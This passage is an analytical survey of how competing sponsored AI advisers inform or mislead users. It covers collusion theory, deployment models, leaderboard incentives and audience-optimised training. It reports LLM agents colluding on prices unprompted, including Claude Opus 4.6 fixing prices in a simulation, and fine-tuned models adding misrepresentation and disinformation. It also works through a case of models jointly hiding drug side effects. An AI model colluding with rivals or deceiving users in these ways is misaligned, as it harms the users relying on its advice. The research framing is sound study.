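Each company sells more by revealing nothing, whatever its rival does, so in equilibrium both stay silent and each sells to a quarter of the consumers. If both revealed everything, each would sell to 34 per cent, because some cautious consumers would start buying. A merged company would therefore disclose both drugs' quality, so blocking the merger would leave consumers less informed.

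This happens because neither company can reveal the quality of the other's drug. Gentzkow and Kamenica rule out such limits by requiring that, whatever the other senders reveal, any one sender can add enough information to reach any result that is more informative than what the others reveal and that the senders could have produced together. They call this a Blackwell-connected environment, after a standard way of ranking information by its usefulness to every possible decision maker.

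The proof defines the collusive outcome as the one that maximises the sum of the senders' payoffs. If that outcome were more informative than some equilibrium, at least one sender would have to prefer it to the equilibrium, since otherwise the sum would not be higher. Under the condition, that sender could produce the collusive outcome alone by revealing more, so the supposed equilibrium would not be an equilibrium. Conversely, if the condition fails, collusion is more informative than competition for some set of aims.

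The result shows only that competition is never less informative than collusion. The two may reveal different things, in which case neither is more informative overall. The result also covers only senders who do not randomise between strategies, because an environment that allows such randomising never satisfies the condition.

Whether a committee meets the condition depends largely on what each model knows and can say. Gentzkow and Kamenica consider two drug firms. If each can commission independent trials of both firms' drugs, the condition holds, and a merger could not make consumers better informed. Models that have all read the same published trials and can report them in any detail resemble these firms. If each firm can test only its own drug, the condition fails, and for some patterns of demand a merger would make consumers better informed. This case resembles a committee whose models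 draw on their sponsors' private data.

### Do language models collude without being told to?

The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), in which Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents based on language models set prices in a simulated market. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on how high prices went. The researchers found that the agents' reasoning about the risk of starting a price war contributed to the high prices.

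In later tests, the agents could communicate. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers colluded more when they could message each other, and that some models colluded more than others. In February 2026, the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had arranged to fix prices with its competitors in a simulated vending-machine business. Andon Labs had instructed it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, but had not suggested fixing prices.

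These results show that models can collude on their own when it serves a goal they were given. They are weaker evidence about advice, because a committee member usually cannot see what the others told the user, while a seller can watch its rivals' prices and respond at once to a cut.

A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose two drug companies each know of a harmful side effect of the other's drug. If both models keep quiet, each company earns 0.5 per patient. If only one model speaks, its company earns 0.8, and if both speak, each earns 0.3. Each company values its income from the next patient at 99 per cent of its income from the current one. Both keep quiet on the understanding that if one speaks, the other will do so from the moment it finds out. If this takes *m* patients, keeping quiet pays as long as

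0.5 ≥ 0.8(1 − 0.99^*m*) + 0.3 × 0.99^*m*,

which means that 0.99^*m* must be at least 0.6. The arrangement can therefore last if a company discovers a breach within 50 patients, but it breaks down if discovery takes longer.

Private conversations make such breaches harder to notice. If the user passes each model's answer to the others for criticism, breaches become easier to spot, but each model also gets a chance to expose its rival. Providers can also monitor one another without her help by putting the same questions to their rivals' public products. If a model's rule changes only when its provider retrains it, the provider may be slow to retaliate even after finding a breach.

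Price experiments also don't reflect that collusion is easier to hide in advice, because a doctor cannot see a warning that no model gave her, while customers can see a high price. Showing collusion in advice would require experiments in which several sponsored models are given the same damaging fact and researchers vary whether the models have access to one another's answers.

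## What changes when providers compete for many users at once?

So far, each provider has tried to influence a single user. But companies sell their models to many customers, and what a company wants from one may conflict with what it wants from another. In their paper on personalisation, Collina and colleagues let several providers compete for several users. Each user compares the providers' conversation rules and uses only the provider whose rule is best for her, as in the selection game. Each provider's utility depends on what all the users do.

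The outcome depends on how the providers deploy their models. In personalised deployment, a provider can give each user a different conversation rule, as a chatbot can if it requires an account and remembers its users. In anonymous deployment, every user gets the same rule, as happens when a provider publishes its model's weights for anyone to download or lets programs call the model without identifying the user.

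### When providers can tailor their models

In personalised deployment, a condition called weak market alignment protects every user. It has two parts. First, provider *j*'s utility must be close to a sum with a separate term for each user *i*:

*Uⱼ* ≈ Σᵢ *mⱼᵢFⱼᵢ(aᵢ,y)* + a constant.

*Fⱼᵢ* measures how much the provider likes user *i*'s action in state *y*, and the non-negative number *mⱼᵢ* measures how much that user matters to it. Second, each user's utility must be close to a non-negative combination of the terms that concern her:

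*uᵢ(aᵢ,y)* ≈ Σⱼ *wⱼᵢFⱼᵢ(aᵢ,y)* + a constant.

The second part is in effect the convex hull condition applied to one user at a time. If the three drug makers each add up their gains from many doctors, they satisfy both parts exactly.

Let *ε*_P be the largest error in the first formula and *ε*_U the largest error in the second. In every equilibrium, user *i*'s expected utility is then at least

*Vᵢ* − 2*ε*_U − 2*ε*_P Σⱼ *wⱼᵢ*/*mⱼᵢ*,

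where *Vᵢ* is her aligned benchmark, based on the information the providers have in common. Only some of the providers have to meet the condition, and the others can have any aims at all.

The proof adapts the one for the selection game. Suppose a user gets less than this in some equilibrium. Any provider that meets the condition could offer her ideal rule to her alone, and she would choose it. The other users see only their own rules and don't change their behavior, so the provider's utility changes only through the term for this user. In equilibrium, no provider can gain by changing what it offers, so *Fⱼᵢ* can rise by at most 2*ε*_P/*mⱼᵢ* on average. Taking the weighted sum over the providers then leads to a contradiction.

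The division by *mⱼᵢ* makes the first part of the condition demanding in a large market. If a provider's utility is an average over a million users, *mⱼᵢ* is one millionth. With weights *wⱼᵢ* that sum to one, an *ε*_P of half a millionth lowers the guarantee by 1, so it guarantees nothing when utilities lie between 0 and 1. Market size does no harm if the provider's gains from its users add up, because *ε*_P is then zero, but often they don't. Suppose a supplier earns 1 if two hospitals both adopt its records system and nothing otherwise. The best formula with a separate term for each hospital adds ½ for each adoption and subtracts ¼, and it is wrong by ¼ in every case.

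Personalisation also makes commitment harder to rely on. A user of an anonymous model can learn about its rule from other people's experience. If the model is personalised, its rule may be different for her, so their experience is weak evidence and she has to run her 1,000 test cases on her own account.

### When everybody gets the same model

With anonymous deployment, weak market alignment no longer rules out bad equilibria. Suppose two traders can each either pick the one share out of 25 that will rise or keep their money in the bank. A correct pick is worth 1, keeping the money is worth 0.05, and a wrong pick is worth nothing. All 25 shares are equally likely to rise, so a blind guess is worth 1/25, or 0.04. That is less than keeping the money is worth, so a trader without advice keeps her money.

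Two providers know which share will rise. Provider 1 gains 1/3 if trader 1 picks correctly and 2/3 if trader 2 keeps her money in the bank. Provider 2 gains 1/3 if trader 2 picks correctly and 2/3 if trader 1 keeps her money in the bank. This satisfies weak market alignment exactly, since trader 1's utility equals the part of provider 1's aims that concerns her plus 0.05 times the corresponding part of provider 2's.

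If neither provider reveals anything, both traders keep their money and each provider gets 2/3. If provider 1 names the share, both traders hear it and both buy it, so provider 1 gets only 1/3. Vague hints do not help it either. The traders have the same information and the same utilities, so any hint that leads one of them to buy with probability *p* has the same effect on the other. Provider 1 then gets at most

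*p*/3 + 2(1 − *p*)/3 = 2/3 − *p*/3.

Silence from both providers is therefore an equilibrium, in which each trader gets 0.05 instead of the 1 an aligned model would give her. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, because neither provider can keep the traders ignorant if the other discloses. Competition can still produce the good outcome, but no longer guarantees it.

With personalised deployment, each provider can inform one trader without informing the other. The providers' utilities are then as follows, with provider 1's first.

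| | Provider 2 says nothing | Provider 2 informs trader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider 1 says nothing | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| Provider 1 informs trader 1 | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

The providers face a Prisoner's Dilemma, so each informs its favoured trader and both traders learn the truth. Collina and colleagues compare this with a result by Thisse and Vives (1988), who showed that firms able to charge each customer a different price can force one another's prices down to cost.

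### A stronger condition

Anonymous deployment is safe if each provider's utility is close to a non-negative weighted sum of the users' utilities, a condition called strong market alignment. This reverses the convex hull condition, because the users' utilities are now combined to approximate each provider's.

If the providers can reveal everything they know, user *i* gets at least *Vᵢ* − 2*ε*/*mᵢ* in every equilibrium, where *mᵢ* is now the largest weight that any provider places on her utility. If she got less, the provider that places this weight could switch to full disclosure. She would gain and no other user would lose, so the provider would gain too, since its utility rises with the users' utilities. When messages are too short for full disclosure, a provider can use its first message to ask who the user is and then follow the rule that suits her best. She has no reason to lie, because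 no other user's rule would serve her better. The guarantee falls only by an amount that depends on the value of one round of conversation.

Few commercial providers are likely to meet this condition. The drug sponsors fail it even with a single doctor. A patient benefit of 0.7 is worth 1.0 to member 1 if it comes from drug 1 and 0.7 if it comes from drug 2, so any formula based on the doctor's utility alone must be wrong by at least 0.15. The theorem then guarantees her only 0.40, less than the 0.53 she gets without advice.

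Personalisation also lets existing users keep their guarantees when a new user arrives, even if her interests break the condition, because nothing a provider does for her affects the others. With a single model for everybody, her arrival can make the outcome worse for people who were doing well.

Suppose a user has to name one of two equally likely states. She gets 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 2/3 for passing. The only provider knows the state, and its utility is half of hers, so it reveals the state. Then a second user with the same utilities arrives. The provider now puts half of its weight on its original utility from the first user and half on making the second user pass. It gets 1/4 if it reveals the state to both users and 2/3 if it tells them nothing, so it tells them nothing, and the first user's utility drops from 1 to 2/3. She is worse off because the provider has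 no competition. A rival with no stake in the second user would gain by revealing the state.

### Testing the conditions on groups of people

Collina and colleagues tested both conditions on OpinionQA, the polling data they had used for individual respondents. This time the users were demographic groups, defined by traits such as political ideology, religion or income, and the questions came from two polls, one from 2017 and one from 2021. A group's utility for an answer was the share of its members who gave that answer. A model's utility was the probability it gave to each group's answer, averaged over the groups.

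For the weak condition, the best non-negative weighting of the models fitted the groups better than the best single model or a simple average did, and the fit improved as the researchers added models. Some groups were persistently harder to fit, and the errors for the hardest were generally 5 to 20 per cent above the average for their category. Among the ideological groups, errors were largest for people who called themselves very conservative.

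Errors for the strong condition were about 30 to 40 per cent larger, though the two figures measure the fit to different things. The guarantees differ by much more than this, because the strong one divides the error by *mᵢ*. With one model, 1/*mᵢ* for the worst-covered ideological group was about 7 for the best model and over 10,000 for the worst. At a factor of 7, an error of 0.05 lowers the guarantee by 2 × 0.05 × 7, or 0.70. One or two more models reduced the factor by orders of magnitude, because different models covered different groups, but the religious groups needed four or five.

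As in the earlier tests, these errors are averages, whereas the theorems use the largest errors. The set-up also guarantees the first part of the weak condition, because each model values an answer equally whichever group gives it. In the trading example, by contrast, providers gained from silence because each wanted different things from different users. Researchers would need evidence about what providers earn from different groups of customers to find out how common such conflicts are.

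### What providers build when users route between models

A provider also decides what its model should be good at. *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) studies this decision when users pick a model for each task, either by themselves or through a router. In the paper, each model gives an answer of a certain value and does not deceive users. The difficulty is that users sometimes pick the wrong model.

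Users choose by the softmax formula from quantal response, so they confuse models most often when the models are close in quality. Suppose *λ* is 1, model A's answer is worth 5 and model B's 1. A user picks B less than 2 per cent of the time and gets about 4.9 on average. If B improves to 4, she picks it 27 per cent of the time and gets about 4.7. B's improvement makes her worse off because she now mistakes it for the best model more often.

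A better choice rule does not fully solve this problem. Donahue and Raghavan consider rules that depend only on the models' values, change smoothly with those values, and never make a model more likely to be picked because a rival has improved. They prove that no such rule can ensure both that improving a model never hurts the user and that adding one never does. For added models to be harmless, the rule must never pick a bad enough model. But as that model improves, the rule must at some point start picking it while it is still the worst available, which lowers the user's average.

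The paper assumes that providers want to maximise their win rate, the probability that a user picks their model, averaged over tasks. Leaderboards where people vote between two answers reward this directly, as does competition for market share. In one of the paper's examples, an existing model gives answers worth 5 on each of two tasks, and a new provider can divide 12 units of value between them. The win rates below are from the paper, and the other figures follow from its formulas.

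| New model's value on the two tasks | Average win rate | User's total value | Win rate times value, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 73% | 11.5 | 8.8 |
| 12 and 0 | 50% | 17.0 | 12.0 |

The user would much prefer a specialist, since she already has a decent model for the other task, but the provider prefers to be slightly better at everything. Once users pick its model for a task nearly every time, improving the model further on that task helps them but brings the provider almost no more business.

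This pattern holds only for strong newcomers. With 8 units to divide, the provider would win 27 per cent of the time if it split them evenly and 48 per cent if it put them all into one task. Donahue and Raghavan prove that if one existing model is worth *v* on each of *T* tasks, a newcomer will equalise its win rates if it has at least 2*Tv* units, and will not if it has *Tv* or fewer.

The same logic applies to small changes to existing models. When two providers compete, each wins whatever share of a task the other doesn't, so a slight improvement on that task adds the same amount to either provider's win rate. Both therefore rank the tasks in the same order and work on the same one first. For the user, the best order for one provider to follow is exactly the reverse of the best order for the other.

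### Rewarding value as well as wins

Donahue and Raghavan propose that leaderboards use a weighted win rate, which multiplies each model's win rate on a task by the value of its answers. In the example with 12 units, the specialist scores 12.0 and the generalist 8.8, so the provider would now build the specialist, which the user prefers. Whenever the ordinary win rate would lead a newcomer to equalise its win rates, the weighted win rate gives users strictly more value.

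The weighted win rate can occasionally do harm when providers make small changes to existing models. With two providers and two tasks, this happens only if one provider is so far behind on both tasks that users would be better off if it did not improve at all. The weighted win rate gives that provider no reason to stay out, because answering never lowers its score.

The researchers also applied their formulas to MT-Bench-101, a benchmark that scores models out of 10 on 13 kinds of task. They let a new model, with 120 points to divide among the tasks, enter a market of the three weakest models. A provider that maximised its win rate would spread the points fairly evenly, with scores between 6.1 and 10. One that maximised the weighted win rate would score 10 on twelve tasks and 0 on the thirteenth. The limit of 10 points per task prevents extreme specialisation, so the user loses the newcomer's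 help on only one task. In comparisons of every pair of models on the benchmark, changes made under the weighted measure never served users worse than those made under the ordinary one.

The analysis leaves out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which beat the other models on most tasks and would have made the choice trivial. The remedy is also hard to apply because people are often bad at putting a number on an answer's value, which is why leaderboards ask them which answer they prefer. Specialists suit a user who can compare many models, but the paper does not consider their drawback for a committee. A user with one excellent model per task has few other competent models to check its answers.

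### Whether competition makes models alike

In Donahue and Raghavan's model, a provider can move value freely from one task to another. In practice, some companies may find it easier to improve at coding and others at writing. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, give each developer its own production function, which describes how investment in a skill turns into performance. If all developers have the same function, there is an equilibrium in which they build models with identical strengths. But if there are two developers and two skills, and each developer gets four times as much as its rival from investing in one of the skills, there is an equilibrium in which each invests only in the skill where it has the advantage.

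Raman and colleagues also examined data from LM Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers, and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Developers' models improved most in the categories where they lagged, but kept their particular strengths. More models now compete near the top, and usage has spread over more developers. Competition for wins has therefore not made models interchangeable so far. This helps a user who routes between them, but models with different strengths can still make the same mistakes, as the evidence on shared errors showed.

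Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, finds a related pattern among people who use AI to compete. Their output is less diverse than would be best, but stronger competition makes it more diverse, because a competitor gains less from an answer that many others also give.

### Training models to win an audience

In the settings discussed so far, users may make mistakes but still tend to choose what is good for them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over an audience that could judge only the messages it was shown. The models wrote sales pitches for real products from Amazon listings, election campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. They were instructed to stay truthful and keep to the source.

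The experiments used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played 20 simulated people with different life stories, who commented on the messages and chose the one they preferred. The first training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the model to write more like the message the majority chose. The second, text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments.

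Both methods made the models more successful. After training with text feedback, Llama beat its untrained version in 55.9% of contests in sales, 54.9% in elections and 52.4% on social media. Qwen's figures were 50.5%, 53.0% and 57.5%. GPT-4o then checked the messages for five kinds of bad behaviour, with the following results for text feedback.

| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
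|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. In one example, the listing for a watch case did not specify the material, but the trained model advertised "soft and flexible silicone material". In another, a post about a bombing changed the reported death toll from at least 78 to 80.

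The paper's abstract reports these changes as percentages of the original rates, which makes some of them sound larger than they are. A "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" means about three more misleading pitches per 1,024. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is larger, from about 17 to 49 posts per 1,024, but it applies only to Qwen, and Llama's rate fell. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. All the comparisons are with models that had not been fine-tuned, so fine-tuning itself, rather than the audience's preferences, may account for part of the change.

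El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by demographic facts such as age, education and income instead of life stories. The trained models still won more often, and on average misrepresentation still rose by 18 per cent and populism by 19 per cent. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6 per cent. There is therefore stronger evidence that this kind of training increases misrepresentation and populism than that it makes models worse in general.

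They also tested the product descriptions on people, who preferred the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 paired comparisons (56.2 per cent), close to the result with the simulated audience. This confirms that the training made the descriptions more attractive to people, but it doesn't show that the false claims were the reason, since only a small fraction of the descriptions contained any.

No replication of the experiment seems to have been published yet, but other work bears on parts of it. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception in bargaining agents and warns of the risk when developers train and deploy agents to maximise financial gain. *Evolving Deception* (2026), a study of agents that bid for contracts, suggests that lying more does not always win more contracts. In contests over several rounds, one group of models won 80 per cent of the time when the instructions did not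 mention deception and 66 per cent when they permitted it, even though the agents lied more often with permission.

It is also unclear whether the trained models know that what they write is false. In the silicone case, the model may have learned to invent attractive details without knowing they were false. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tries to separate invention from deception by checking what a model knows before counting a false statement as deception. It also trains models on rewards for business results and for honesty, and cautions that where training had no effect, the particular settings may be the reason.

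### Winning approval and giving value

The users in these experiments differ from those in the theorems on rivalry, so the two sets of results are compatible. In the selection game, the user notices when a member switches to a better rule and rewards that member. El and Zou's audiences saw two messages and never received the product, so they could reward only what sounded good.

Suppose a member's honest answers are worth 0.70 to a user, and she rates them at 0.70. A rival's embellished answers are worth 0.60, but she rates them at 0.75. She chooses the rival, and the first member cannot win her back with honest answers. The proof fails at the step where she switches to the ideal rule, no matter how closely the average of the members' utilities matches hers. Weighting a leaderboard by value wouldn't help if the values were her own ratings, since the embellished answers would score higher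 there too. She needs a measure that embellishment cannot raise, such as the results of following the advice or the accuracy of claims she can check.

In a large market, users who check can also protect those who do not. Suppose 56 per cent of the customers who go by appearances choose an embellished pitch over an honest one, while customers who check the facts always choose the honest one. If a share *x* of all customers check, the honest pitch wins

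*x* + 0.44(1 − *x*)

of the contests. This is more than half once *x* exceeds about 11 per cent, so a fairly small minority of careful customers can make honesty the more profitable policy for everybody.

That protection depends on anonymous deployment. A provider that can recognise its customers can send an honest pitch to those who check and an embellished one to the rest. Personalisation therefore helps users who judge value correctly, because rivals must compete for each of them separately, but less careful users lose the benefit of sharing a model with careful ones.
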